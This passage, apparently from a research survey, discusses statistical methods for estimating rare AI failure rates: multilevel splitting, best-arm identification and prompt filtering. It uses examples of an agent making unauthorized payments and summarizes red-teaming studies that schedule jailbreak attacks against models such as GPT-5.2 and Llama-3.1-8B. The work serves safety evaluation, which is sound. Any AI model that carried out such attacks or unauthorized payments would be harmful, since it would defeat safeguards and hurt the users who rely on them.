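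That test doesn't settle the question for agents. Yang and colleagues ran it as a possible baseline and did not develop it further. A single token can also appear with little warning, whereas an agent usually has to take several steps before it can do serious damage. Splitting should work better when those steps are necessary and visible.

### Failures that give no early warning

Some failures skip the steps that the score measures. Suppose 70% of the agent's unauthorized payments go through the five stages, while the other 30% happen in a single step. In those runs the agent works normally, without reaching even stage 1, and then executes a script that sends the money. The total rate is still 1 in 100,000, so the sudden failures occur at a rate of 3 in a million.

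The evaluators' first batch of 1,000 runs has a 0.3% chance of containing a sudden failure. If it contains none, they discard every run that is still below stage 1, including any that could have failed suddenly after a restart. Later batches contain only continuations that have already passed stage 1, so they can't fail suddenly. The evaluators' estimate is then about 7 in a million, which is 30% too low. From the variation they can observe, they would still estimate a relative error of about 21%.

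If a sudden failure does appear in the first batch, it passes every level at once. Its copies soon outnumber the others, and the final estimate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the average is right:

0.997 × 0.000007 + 0.003 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

Few evaluators would repeat the procedure hundreds of times, though, so nearly all of them would report the lower figure.

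Theorems about splitting guarantee that the estimate is correct on average over many runs, but not that a typical run comes close to the true rate. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased if refreshing is perfect, however many samples are discarded at each step. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that it is also unbiased for the practical method of copying a path up to a level and simulating the rest. This result holds for any score function and any number of copies.

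Their experiments also show that this can mean little for a single estimate. They simulated a particle moving at random between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower route. They estimated the probability that it would reach the far valley before returning to the near one, which in one setting was roughly 1 in 10 billion. They ran the procedure 6 million times with each of three scores.

When the score was the particle's horizontal position, the average of the 6 million estimates was 6.5 in 100 billion, but leaving out the highest 1,000 lowered it to 1.0 in 100 billion. With a better score, the distance from the starting valley, the average depended less on a few extreme estimates. Leaving out the highest 1,000 lowered it only from 6.2 to 4.8 in 100 billion.

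Statisticians call this pattern "apparent bias". The estimates look biased because the rare, very high ones haven't appeared yet, and their absence also makes the measured variance much too small. For a still rarer event, the confidence intervals for the three scores did not overlap even after 6 million repetitions.

A perfect score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it when there are too few copies. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the procedure replaces the lowest-scoring copy at each step. By a formula that Bréhier and colleagues cite, the median estimate would be about 44% too low with ten copies and less than 1% too low with 1,000.

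Because the estimate is unbiased for every score, evaluators can repeat the procedure with different scores and compare the results. If the estimates differ by more than their error bars allow, at least one is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different scores can miss the same failure. For example, two scores for the payment agent could both depend on whether it opens the payment system, and so both miss the script.

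The levels also need to be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event, as Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues showed in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*. They judged efficiency by asymptotic optimality, which means roughly that the required number of samples grows more slowly than any power of the event's rarity. Splitting often fails to meet this standard even with appropriate levels, so the budget estimates in the table above describe a favourable case.

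### When many runs have the same score

Ties can also cause errors, and they are common if a judge scores runs from 1 to 10 or counts completed stages. Suppose the evaluators plan to discard the lowest 900 of 1,000 runs, but 950 runs share the lowest score. They should discard all 950 and use 0.05 as the factor. If they instead keep 50 of the tied runs so that 100 survive as planned, they record a factor of 0.1 without having reached a higher level. The procedure then takes extra steps, and each one lowers the estimate again.

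Bréhier and colleagues tested two faulty ways of handling ties on a problem with a true probability of 1.2 in 10 billion. The first always discarded a fixed number of paths, even when others had the same score as the last one discarded. Its average estimate was 1.4 in a trillion, too low by a factor of nearly 100. The second also allowed new paths to start from states exactly at the current level instead of above it, and its average estimate was about half the true value. For a much more common event, with a probability of 3.6 in 10,000, the first version's average was too low by a factor of two and the second's by about 10%. Unlike the problem of sudden failures, these errors don't disappear when evaluators average more repetitions.

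### Why the ideal score is out of reach

The best score for an unfinished response would be the probability that it ends in failure. This probability covers every route to failure, including sudden ones, and weights each by how likely it is. But the ideal proposal was impractical because it required this same quantity. Yang and colleagues point out that computing it includes the problem of estimating the failure rate, because the score equals the failure rate before the response has begun.

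Training a second model to predict the score doesn't avoid the difficulty, because when only 1 in 100,000 responses is a failure, ordinary sampling gives that model few failures to learn from.

Splitting can still work with a score that is only roughly right, because the score affects how reliable the estimate is but not its long-run average. In practice, it may be hard to find a score that rises before most failures. In their image experiments, Webb and colleagues could measure how close the network came to preferring a wrong label. Bank fraud has no such natural scale, which also makes it hard to find a surrogate for training a proposal.

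### Moving towards higher scores without levels

Dorman and colleagues, whose method Yang and colleagues tested against their own, began with behaviours that already have a numerical scale. Their February 2026 paper studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it would write text rated very hard to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They also measured the log probability of whole outputs.

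Their Markov chain regenerates outputs from random points. Its bias toward high scores increases over ten stages, with no hard levels. A final calculation combines all the samples and corrects for this bias. A separate set of chains searches for unusually low scores.

They compared this with 4.2 million ordinary 100-token outputs, which took about the same number of generated tokens. The chains reached scores that ordinary sampling never produced and gave much narrower error ranges in the tails. The chains also revealed that the model gave a high probability to some of the least readable outputs, which repeated the same syllable dozens of times.

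The estimates for the most extreme scores are still rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues judged them likely to be of the right order of magnitude. They had no independent measurements to check the estimates against.

The method needs only completions from the target model, as long as an evaluator can have the model continue from a chosen point. Dorman and colleagues expect choosing the score to be a major difficulty in practice. For properties absent from almost all outputs, they say, evaluators will need a smoother quantity that correlates well with the property.

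Even a well-matched score may not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' test, the chains never produced the tokens with rates below about 1 in 100,000, and the score only weakly affected the other two tokens. It less than doubled the frequency of the more common one and made the other about six times as common. The rarest token had a rate of 1.4 in 100 million, so a sixfold increase would still have left its expected number of appearances in 128,000 outputs far below one.

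### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu found a usable score by giving up text. Their July 2026 method works on the tiny models and random prompts of the ARC benchmark, where the task is to estimate how often a particular token will be the model's top choice. The model calculates a logit for every possible token from its final activations, and the score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. This score rises gradually as the activations change, and the target token becomes the top choice when the score reaches zero.

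Parulekar and Liu first record activations from ordinary prompts and fit a probability distribution to them. They then apply adaptive splitting to samples from that distribution. They refresh the copies with a Markov chain whose steps tend to move towards typical activations, and they reject any step that takes the score below the current level. The procedure changes activations directly, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that would produce them.

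For rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the splitting estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of activation extrapolation, the earlier method that recombines parts of different activations. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. But the errors from splitting varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. Importance sampling on prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that produced them.

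Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu built a loss function that makes this choice explicit. For a true rate q and an estimate e, the loss is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high have the same loss at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the low estimate's loss is about 4.8 times the high one's, or about 26 times if both are off by a factor of 100. Another weight makes the same relative error count about equally at every failure rate.

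With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α = 2, activation extrapolation performed best because it tends to overestimate, which protected it from the heavier penalty on underestimates. Rather than rely on this tendency, evaluators who worry more about underestimates could report a less biased estimate with a stated safety margin, which readers would find easier to interpret than a bias of unknown size.

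The method's main weakness is the fitted distribution. Splitting estimates how often the event would occur under that distribution, so any error in its tails carries over to the estimate. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. In tuning, the bell curve's median loss was about five times higher. They traced some of their worst underestimates to the remaining mismatch. Splitting may also reach activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu have not tested the method on larger models, realistic prompts or longer outputs.

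### Learning the score from known failures

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply splitting to judged harms. It constructs a score from known failures and known harmless cases. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how far the case lies in the direction of the failures. The method then uses ordinary subset simulation, with adaptive levels and Markov-chain refreshing.

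The first test of the method used handwritten digits that a network misclassified after small random changes to the image. The average failure rate was about 4 in 1,000. The best scores gave estimates within about 0.3% of that figure, while a conventional version of subset simulation put the rate at 9.6 in 1,000. Failures at this rate aren't very rare, though. The new method took roughly 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, compared with a million for the naive sampling used to calculate the reference rate.

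Wang and colleagues attacked the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a second model that rewrote its requests over up to 20 turns. A third model, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses and provided the internal representations used to compute the score. The score that worked best was a response's position along the direction in which these representations varied most.

A high score and a true failure are not the same thing, so the method includes a correction. Splitting estimates the probability of the high-score region, which then has to be converted into the probability of a failure:

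failure rate = P(high score) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. Suppose 2 responses in 10,000 score highly, precision is 90%, and recall is 60%. The failure rate is then 2 × 0.9/0.6, or 3 in 10,000.

The correction requires labelled examples, and evaluators could count the share of failures in those directly. Within any labelled set, precision divided by recall equals the number of failures divided by the number of high-scoring responses, so multiplying that ratio by the share of high-scoring responses gives the same share of failures. The correction saves work only if evaluators can apply it to unlabelled responses, which requires precision and recall to be the same for those responses as for the labelled ones.

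Precision and recall changed when the attack changed. Wang and colleagues applied the score to a second kind of attack, which optimizes strings of text. With the original correction, the estimate was 0.58 times the target, understating the risk by about 42%. After they recalculated precision and recall using examples of the new attack, the error fell to 2.93%. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't have those examples yet.

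For the first attack, the estimates had a mean error of 2.6% relative to the reference rates. But the reference rates came from a finite set of conversations, and their 95% intervals extended on average 27.9% to either side, so the estimates could be much further from the true rates. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as agreement within the reference's uncertainty.

The failures in this experiment were also common: between 5% and 25% of attacks succeeded, depending on the turn. Wang and colleagues made them rare by assuming that only a small fraction of users, such as 1 in 1,000, are attackers, and multiplying the success rate by that fraction. This is a reasonable way to describe a population of users, but it doesn't test whether splitting can find a failure that the target model produces only once in 100,000 tries. Evaluators could measure a 5% success rate by naive sampling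 and multiply it by the fraction of attackers afterwards.

Results also depended heavily on the choice of score. The score with the lowest error on handwritten digits produced an average error of about 40 times the reference rate on the language-model task. When attackers are rare, even a slight overlap between harmless and harmful scores can cause errors this large. If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, the estimate doubles when a harmless response is just a thousandth as likely as a harmful one to score highly.

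Wang and colleagues propose choosing between kinds of score by measuring how little the scores of harmless cases overlap with those of harmful ones. This measure ranked six kinds of score in nearly the right order, but they treat the result as preliminary evidence because there were only six. The measure requires examples of failures, so it can't reveal that a score misses a kind of failure nobody has seen.

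*SCARCE* has a mathematical guarantee that limits only overestimation. If the estimated factors are not too high on average, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true probability of the region it targets, so the true probability is probably more than a twentieth of the estimate. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the truth, and a procedure that always returned zero would satisfy it. The paper's appendix describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound, but this doesn't follow from the guarantee. If the learned score misses the sudden payments in the agent example, the estimate can be far too low without violating the guarantee.

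## Can best-arm identification find the worst prompts or attacks when failures are rare?

Unlike splitting, best-arm identification needs only the judge's yes or no, not a score. But it answers a narrower question: which of a set of options, called arms, has the highest failure rate? An arm may be a prompt, a scenario for an agent or an attack method. Each try of an attack method applies it to a prompt drawn from a stated list, and the arm's failure rate is an average over that list.

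Much of the research on dividing tries among arms aims instead to collect as many successes as possible along the way. A company testing advertisements wants clicks during the test as well as after it, so every try on a poor advertisement costs money. Evaluators who only want to name the worst prompt don't mind how many failures they see while looking, so they can use many tries on a close rival.

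Researchers also distinguish two ways of limiting the search. With fixed confidence, the evaluators choose an acceptable chance of naming the wrong arm, such as 5%, and keep sampling until they reach it. With a fixed budget, they choose the number of queries and accept whatever chance of error results. Evaluators with 100,000 queries have a fixed budget. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that, if nobody knows beforehand how hard the problem is, every fixed-budget method will on some problems need more queries than fixed-confidence methods do, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of arms.

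### Sequential halving

The standard fixed-budget method is sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced. According to *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023), methods of this type, which split the budget into phases and drop arms after each one, also do best in numerical tests. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, set out the steps:

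1. Divide the budget equally among log₂K rounds, rounded up, where K is the number of arms.
2. In each round, divide that round's queries equally among the remaining arms.
3. Keep the half with the highest failure rates in that round and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until one arm is left, and name it.

Suppose the evaluators have 256 arms and 100,000 queries, which makes eight rounds of 12,500 queries each. The last column shows the probability that an arm with a failure rate of 0.005 would produce no failures in the round.

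| Round | Arms left | Tries per arm | Chance of no failures at a rate of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 48 | 79% |
| 2 | 128 | 97 | 61% |
| 3 | 64 | 195 | 38% |
| 4 | 32 | 390 | 14% |
| 5 | 16 | 781 | 2% |
| 6 | 8 | 1,562 | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 4 | 3,125 | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 6,250 | under 0.1% |

The two arms that reach the final round get about 12,400 tries each over the eight rounds, compared with 390 under an even split of the budget. This is a sensible way to separate arms with similar failure rates, provided that the early rounds drop the right ones.

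### What rarity does

With rare failures, even two arms are hard to tell apart. Suppose their rates are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the higher, and each gets n tries. The numbers of failures, X₁ and X₂, then nearly follow Poisson distributions with means np₁ and np₂. The chance that the safer arm shows at least as many failures as the more dangerous one is, for any positive t, at most the average of e^(t(X₂ − X₁)), which is

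exp[np₂(e^t − 1) + np₁(e^(−t) − 1)]

This is smallest when e^t = √(p₁/p₂), which gives

chance of error ≤ exp[−n(√p₁ − √p₂)²]

For rates of 0.002 and 0.001, the squared difference between their square roots is 0.000172, so getting the bound down to 5% takes about 17,500 tries per arm. The bound is conservative; a normal approximation gives about 8,000. A budget of 100,000 queries would therefore cover only about 5 to 12 such arms. For rates of 20% and 10%, the same bound requires only about 175 tries per arm.

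Sequential halving is meant to avoid using that many tries on every arm, but its first round gives each of the 256 arms only 48. An arm with a failure rate of 0.005 has a 79% chance of producing no failures in those 48 tries. If the other arms produce none either, they are all tied, and the method has about a 50% chance of dropping the most dangerous one.

Even in what should be the easiest case, where no other arm can fail, the whole procedure identifies the right arm only 31% of the time. Carrying counts over from earlier rounds raises this to 46%. An even split of 390 tries per arm would succeed 86% of the time, because a single failure is enough to identify the arm. In some versions, such as the one in *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026), a dropped arm gets no more samples but can still be chosen at the end. That wouldn't help here, because there would be no evidence for choosing an arm that was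 dropped with no failures.

Halving does better than an even split when the other arms also fail occasionally, but neither is reliable enough to depend on. If the other 255 arms each fail once in 1,000 tries, an even split finds the right arm in only about a fifth of runs, because the right arm averages only two failures and about two of the others will show three or more by luck. By a rough calculation, halving with carried-over counts finds the right arm about a third of the time.

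The published guarantees don't help at these rates. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) bounds the chance that sequential halving returns an arm whose rate is more than ε below the highest:

3 log₂K × exp[−ε²T/(32K log₂K)]

where T is the budget. With 256 arms, 100,000 queries and ε = 0.005, this comes to about 24, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Bringing it down to 5% would take about 16 billion queries. And if the highest rate is itself 0.005, an arm that never fails would count as close enough. The bound is this weak partly because it makes no use of the fact that rare failures vary little from try to try. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) does use differences in variance, by adjusting each arm's share of the tries to how much its results vary. But evaluators would have to estimate those variances, and an arm with no failures so far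 would appear to have none.

In the bank-fraud example, sequential halving gives each of the 1,000 prompts ten tries in the first round. It would find the worst prompt, which fails once in 20 tries, at most 64% of the time, compared with about 96% for an even split of 100 tries per prompt. A simple two-stage plan combines the advantages of both. The evaluators first try every prompt 60 times, which gives the worst prompt a 95% chance of failing at least once. About three of the fifty prompts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will probably fail too. The evaluators then split the remaining 40,000 queries among the four or so prompts that failed. Each gets about 10,000 tries, enough to measure the worst prompt's rate with a relative error of about 4%. The plan works because the first stage is long enough that the worst prompt will probably fail at least once. If its rate were 1 in 1,000, 100,000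 queries would be too few to give all 1,000 prompts a long enough first stage.

Some evaluators want to know which prompts fail more often than a stated rate, such as 1 in 1,000, rather than which prompt is worst. Threshold versions of best-arm identification compare each arm with that fixed rate instead of with the other arms, so the answer may be several arms or none. Flagging a prompt that fails once in 20 tries takes few queries. By the rule of three, however, showing that a safe prompt's rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries without a failure, so 100,000 queries would clear about 33 prompts.

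### An algorithm built for rare events

*Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies arms that nearly always give no reward and occasionally give a large one. Its main example is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks and few of those buy. The paper assumes that rarer rewards are larger, so that the arms' average rewards are of similar size. But red-teaming usually counts all failures equally, so an arm with much rarer failures is safer. The closest match would be an evaluation that weights failures by severity, so that a very rare but disastrous failure could make a prompt the worst one.

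They work with fixed confidence and start from a method called Track and Stop. After each batch of samples, it calculates how the tries should be divided if the rates observed so far were correct, then samples in those proportions. It stops when the evidence for the leading arm passes a threshold. Every arm gets some minimum number of tries, so none goes without. The calculation is slow, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues speed it up by treating the number of payments from each arm as a Poisson variable. The information that one try gives for telling a payment probability p from another value q then simplifies to

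p log(p/q) + q − p

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two versions in four simulated problems with three or five arms, allowing a 1% chance of error. The approximate version needed 2% to 13% more samples. They describe it as 6 to 12 times faster, but the run times they list for one problem imply nearly 15 times.

This saves time in deciding where to sample next, but that time is trivial when each sample is a query to a large language model. The number of samples went up slightly, and it was already large, between about 1 million and 17 million for at most five arms. The paper's analysis also shows why no cleverer rule could avoid needing so many. Zeros carry little information, so any method has to wait for some nonzero rewards before it can stop, and the total number of samples grows in inverse proportion to the rarest arm's probability of a nonzero reward.

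### Scheduling a fixed library of attacks

Information from outside the test could reduce the number of tries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examined two such sources, success rates from earlier tests and another language model's assessment, along with results from the current test. For each harmful request in JailbreakBench, a scheduler ranked a library of 30 known attack methods, and the evaluators tried them in that order until one succeeded or they had made five attempts. The aim was to succeed within five attempts, not to identify the best method.

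The simplest scheduler sorted the options by their success rates on a separate set of 50 requests. A second gave GPT-4o those rates, along with descriptions of the options and the target model, and asked it to rank the options for each request. A third used Thompson sampling, which keeps a Beta distribution for each option's success rate, starting from the earlier results. Before each request, it draws a random rate from every distribution and sorts the options by these draws, so options with uncertain rates sometimes rank near the top. It then updates the distributions for the options it tried. The last scheduler combined GPT-4o's ranking with feedback from earlier requests.

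The table shows how often GPT-5.2 failed within five attempts. In the third column, a separate model, Llama Guard, screened the conversation. In the fourth, the schedulers had no earlier success rates, so the simplest one used a random order. The token counts are averages per request for the undefended model when the schedulers had earlier success rates.

| Scheduler | No defence | With screening | No earlier rates | Tokens for attacks | Tokens for ranking |
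|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rates only | 77% | 19% | 19% | 3,535 | 0 |
| With language-model guidance | 79% | 28% | 55% | 3,357 | 11,885 |
| With feedback (Thompson sampling) | 78% | 25% | 64% | 2,426 | 0 |
| With guidance and feedback | 80% | 35% | 61% | 2,446 | 11,885 |

Earlier rates were nearly sufficient when the conditions hadn't changed. Screening moved the top-ranked option out of the top ten and made the seventh-ranked option the best. Guidance and feedback recovered part of the loss. Feedback could also do harm when the old order was already good. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling cut the share of requests that succeeded on the first attempt from 59% to 50%, because it used some first attempts on options that turned out to be worse. Its five-attempt rate also varied by 2 to 8 percentage points depending on the order of the requests, compared with at most 2 for the combined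 scheduler.

The guided schedulers used about 12,000 tokens per request on ranking alone, several times what the attacks used on the undefended model. About 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache, which usually makes it cheaper. Guidance added only about two points to Thompson sampling when there was no defence, but it added nine points under screening.

None of this tests rare failures, since even the lowest success rate in the table is 19%. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, a hundred requests with five attempts each would produce half a success on average, and the feedback would be almost all zeros. Rates measured earlier would have the same problem unless they came from far more attempts. Guidance doesn't depend on seeing successes, so it might hold up better, but nobody seems to have tested it at such low rates. The schedule also doesn't compare options fairly, because those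 near the end of the order are hardly ever tried.

### Stopping at the first success

The scheduling study stopped work on a request as soon as one attempt succeeded. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, did the same with agents and applied survival analysis to the results. Medical researchers developed these methods to study the time until an event such as death. Here the event is the first success, and time is the number of strategies tried. They ran 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks, with up to ten strategies for each version and up to ten conversational turns per strategy.

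A task that withstands all ten strategies is "censored" at ten, meaning that breaking it would take more than ten, if it can be broken at all. The discovery curve, D(s), is the share of tasks broken by the first s strategies. Since every unbroken task gets all ten, D(s) can be calculated by simply counting the broken tasks. Talokar and colleagues summarize the curve by adding up D(1) to D(10). If two agents each fail on 60% of tasks, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth, the sums are 6 and 0.6, even though the attack success rate after ten strategies is 60% for both.

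Reducing the limit from ten strategies to five lowered the measured harm by an average of 9.4% across five target models. Harm was measured as the best score any strategy achieved on a checklist of harmful steps. This score fell by about 13% for both GPT-5.1 (from 34.1 to 29.7) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 32.3 to 28.0), and by about 7% for the three models with higher scores. Stopping early therefore missed a larger share of the harm in the safer models, and the effect would probably be larger for rarer failures.

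Stopping at the first success saves many queries when successes are common, but in the bank-fraud example, with up to 100 tries per prompt, it would save only about 320 of the 100,000 queries because most prompts never produce a success. It would also leave only about 20 tries for the worst prompt, which the evaluators most need to measure.

It also distorts the measured rate. If the first failure comes on try N, the natural estimate of the prompt's rate is 1/N. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give its average over many repetitions for a true rate p:

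average of 1/N = p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

The average estimate is about 0.007, seven times the true rate, when the true rate is 0.001. Occasional early failures produce very high estimates, and long waits can't offset them because no estimate can fall below zero. If each prompt gets at most ten tries and prompts with no failure count as zero, the average falls to about 0.003. Evaluators who want to stop early can instead wait for a fixed number of failures, k ≥ 2, and use the unbiased estimate (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of tries.

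### Why the winner looks worse than it is

Dividing tries according to earlier results biases the observed rates, even if the evaluators fix the total number of tries in advance. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under common rules for favouring promising arms, each arm's observed rate is too low on average. An arm that fails unusually often at first gets more tries, which pull its observed rate back towards the truth, while an arm that fails unusually rarely gets few further tries to correct its low rate.

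In the paper's smallest example, each of two arms gets one try, and the arm that did better gets the third try. Ties go to arm 1. If both true rates are 50%, arm 1's observed rate averages 43.75%.

The winning arm's observed rate is biased in the opposite direction. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas proved in a 2020 paper that under sequential halving, an arm's observed rate is too high on average in the runs where it wins and too low in the runs where it loses. This is consistent with the result of Nie and colleagues, which covers a fixed arm over all runs, whereas the winner may be a different arm in each run.

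When failures are rare, the winner's bias can be very large. Suppose all 256 arms have a true rate of 0.001 and each gets 390 tries. The arm with the most failures will usually have three, so the evaluators would report a rate of 0.0077, nearly eight times the true rate, for a prompt that is no more dangerous than the others.

The bias in dropped arms is easier to overlook, and it understates their risk. Shin and colleagues warn of "a false sense of comfort" about options that a threshold test has dropped. By the rule of three, a prompt dropped after 48 tries without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. Identifying the worst prompt does not measure how much of the total risk comes from such dropped prompts.

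The simplest way to remove selection bias from the winner's estimated rate is to test the winner again and calculate the rate from the new tries alone. With 10,000 new tries, the estimate of a 0.005 rate would have a relative error of about 14%. In the two-stage plan for the bank-fraud prompts, the second stage already provides these tries, as long as the evaluators exclude the first 60 from the calculation.

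Nie and colleagues tested a more general version, which takes two samples at every step, one to choose the next arm and one only for estimation. This removed the bias for every arm, but in their short experiments it raised the mean squared error by between 1% and 35%, because half the data was not used in the estimates. A correction based on the exact selection rule left at most 18% of the original bias and also reduced the error, but it requires evaluators to know the rule and add random noise to its decisions. Weighting each result by its chance of selection also gave unbiased estimates, but with two to four times the error of the uncorrected rates.

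Confidence intervals also need correcting. An ordinary 95% interval assumes the number of tries was fixed in advance. If evaluators check it after every batch and stop when it looks decisive, it will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Statisticians have developed wider intervals that are valid at every stopping point at once, and tests based on the same principle. Shin and colleagues used one such test in their 2019 simulations. Its error rate stayed within the promised limit, but the observed averages were still biased when it stopped, so the estimate at the centre of a valid interval can still be wrong.

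These intervals also have to account for the selection of the winner. One way is to divide the permitted error probability among the arms, so that all the intervals, including the winner's, are probably right at once. With 256 arms, each interval may be wrong only about once in 5,000 times. For an arm with no failures in n tries, that raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 8.5/n, even before the evaluators allow for stopping early.

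## How much of the risk does a filter discard?

A filter is any rule that stops querying some items because of early results or a predicted risk. For example, sequential halving drops half of the remaining arms after each round. The simplest filter drops every prompt that produces no failure in its first few tries. Others drop prompts that a statistical model rates as low risk, or rely on a stand-in that takes less compute, such as a smaller model in place of the target model or a quick classifier in place of the full judge. A hard filter never returns to the items it drops.

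### Dropping prompts with no early failure

If tries are independent, a filter that allows n tries drops a prompt with failure rate p with probability

(1 − p)^n

With five tries, this is 77% for a prompt that fails once in 20 tries and 99.5% for one that fails once in 1,000.

Each dropped prompt takes its failure rate with it. If E stands for the average over the distribution of prompts, the dropped prompts contribute E[p(1 − p)^n] to the population failure rate, which is E[p]. Therefore

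share of risk discarded = E[p(1 − p)^n]/E[p]

When per-prompt rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, this becomes a product of n fractions:

β/(α + β + 1) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 2) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n)

For Beta(0.4, 4) and five tries, the product is 4/5.4 × 5/6.4 × 6/7.4 × 7/8.4 × 8/9.4, or 0.33. The filter drops 71% of the prompts and 33% of the risk, which may be a reasonable trade-off. For Beta(0.1, 100), where the average failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, it drops 99.5% of the prompts and 95% of the risk.

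| Per-prompt failure rates | Average rate | Risk discarded after 5 tries | After 20 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.4, 4) | 9% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| Beta(0.1, 100) | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 82% | 47% |
| Bank-fraud prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 88% | 67% | 46% |

The filter discards the largest share of the risk when even the dangerous prompts rarely fail. The bank-fraud prompts have the lowest average failure rate in the table, but the filter discards slightly less of their risk than it does for the Beta(0.1, 100) prompts, because half the bank-fraud risk comes from one prompt that fails once in 20 tries. After 100 tries, that prompt has almost certainly failed at least once, so the filter keeps it. Nearly all the discarded risk comes from the fifty prompts that fail once in 1,000 tries.

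The two-stage plan for finding the worst bank-fraud prompt tried every prompt 60 times, then concentrated on those that had produced a failure. It discards 49% of the risk on average, which doesn't matter if the company only wants to identify the worst prompt. Sequential halving discards about 40% of the risk in its first round alone, mostly by breaking ties at random.

These losses become errors when evaluators measure the surviving prompts with new tries and count the dropped ones as zero. With five tries per prompt in the filter, the bank-fraud evaluators would report 0.12 in 10,000 on average, instead of 1 in 10,000. In about 60% of cases no prompt would survive, and they would report zero. Averaging the first five tries across all 1,000 prompts still gives an unbiased estimate, because the survivors' early results are too high on average by exactly enough to offset the zeros from the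 dropped prompts.

For any distribution of rates, a five-try filter can remove at most 6.7 percentage points from the population failure rate, because p(1 − p)^n is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). That limit is 670 times the whole bank-fraud rate. Guaranteeing a loss of less than 1 in 10,000 would take about 3,700 tries on every prompt.

Evaluators can also estimate the discarded risk from their own results. A prompt with failure probability p produces exactly one failure in n + 1 tries with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. If evaluators try every prompt six times, they can divide the share of prompts with exactly one failure by six to get an unbiased estimate of the risk that a five-try filter would discard. This estimate is noisy when failures are rare. The bank-fraud evaluators could expect an average of about 0.5 prompts with exactly one failure, so their estimate would usually be either zero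 or 1.7 in 10,000, whereas the true value is 0.9 in 10,000.

### Five tries followed by 150

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Keita and Akin Broadwater measured how many failing prompts such a filter misses. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a public test set that covers risk categories from regulations and company policies. They sampled five responses to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

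| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per response, 5 tries | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate per response, 150 tries | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 tries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-try run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

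The average failure rate barely changed, while the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. This qualifies a conclusion from an earlier paper by the first author, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), which tried about 225 AIRBench prompts three times each on four models. In 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, all three responses passed. After further sampling, Broadwater concluded that shallow testing underestimates how often failures occur. But if tries are independent, the expected failure rate per response is the same with three tries as with 100, and shallow testing instead underestimates how many prompts can fail.

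The stable averages include every prompt, so they don't show that dropping the clean-looking ones would be harmless. The published counts don't give the dropped prompts' share of the failure rate, but fitting a Beta distribution to the average rate and the number of prompts that failed gives a rough estimate. The estimated share is about 10% for Qwen. For Gemma, it is 18% using the five-try run and 25% using the 150-try run.

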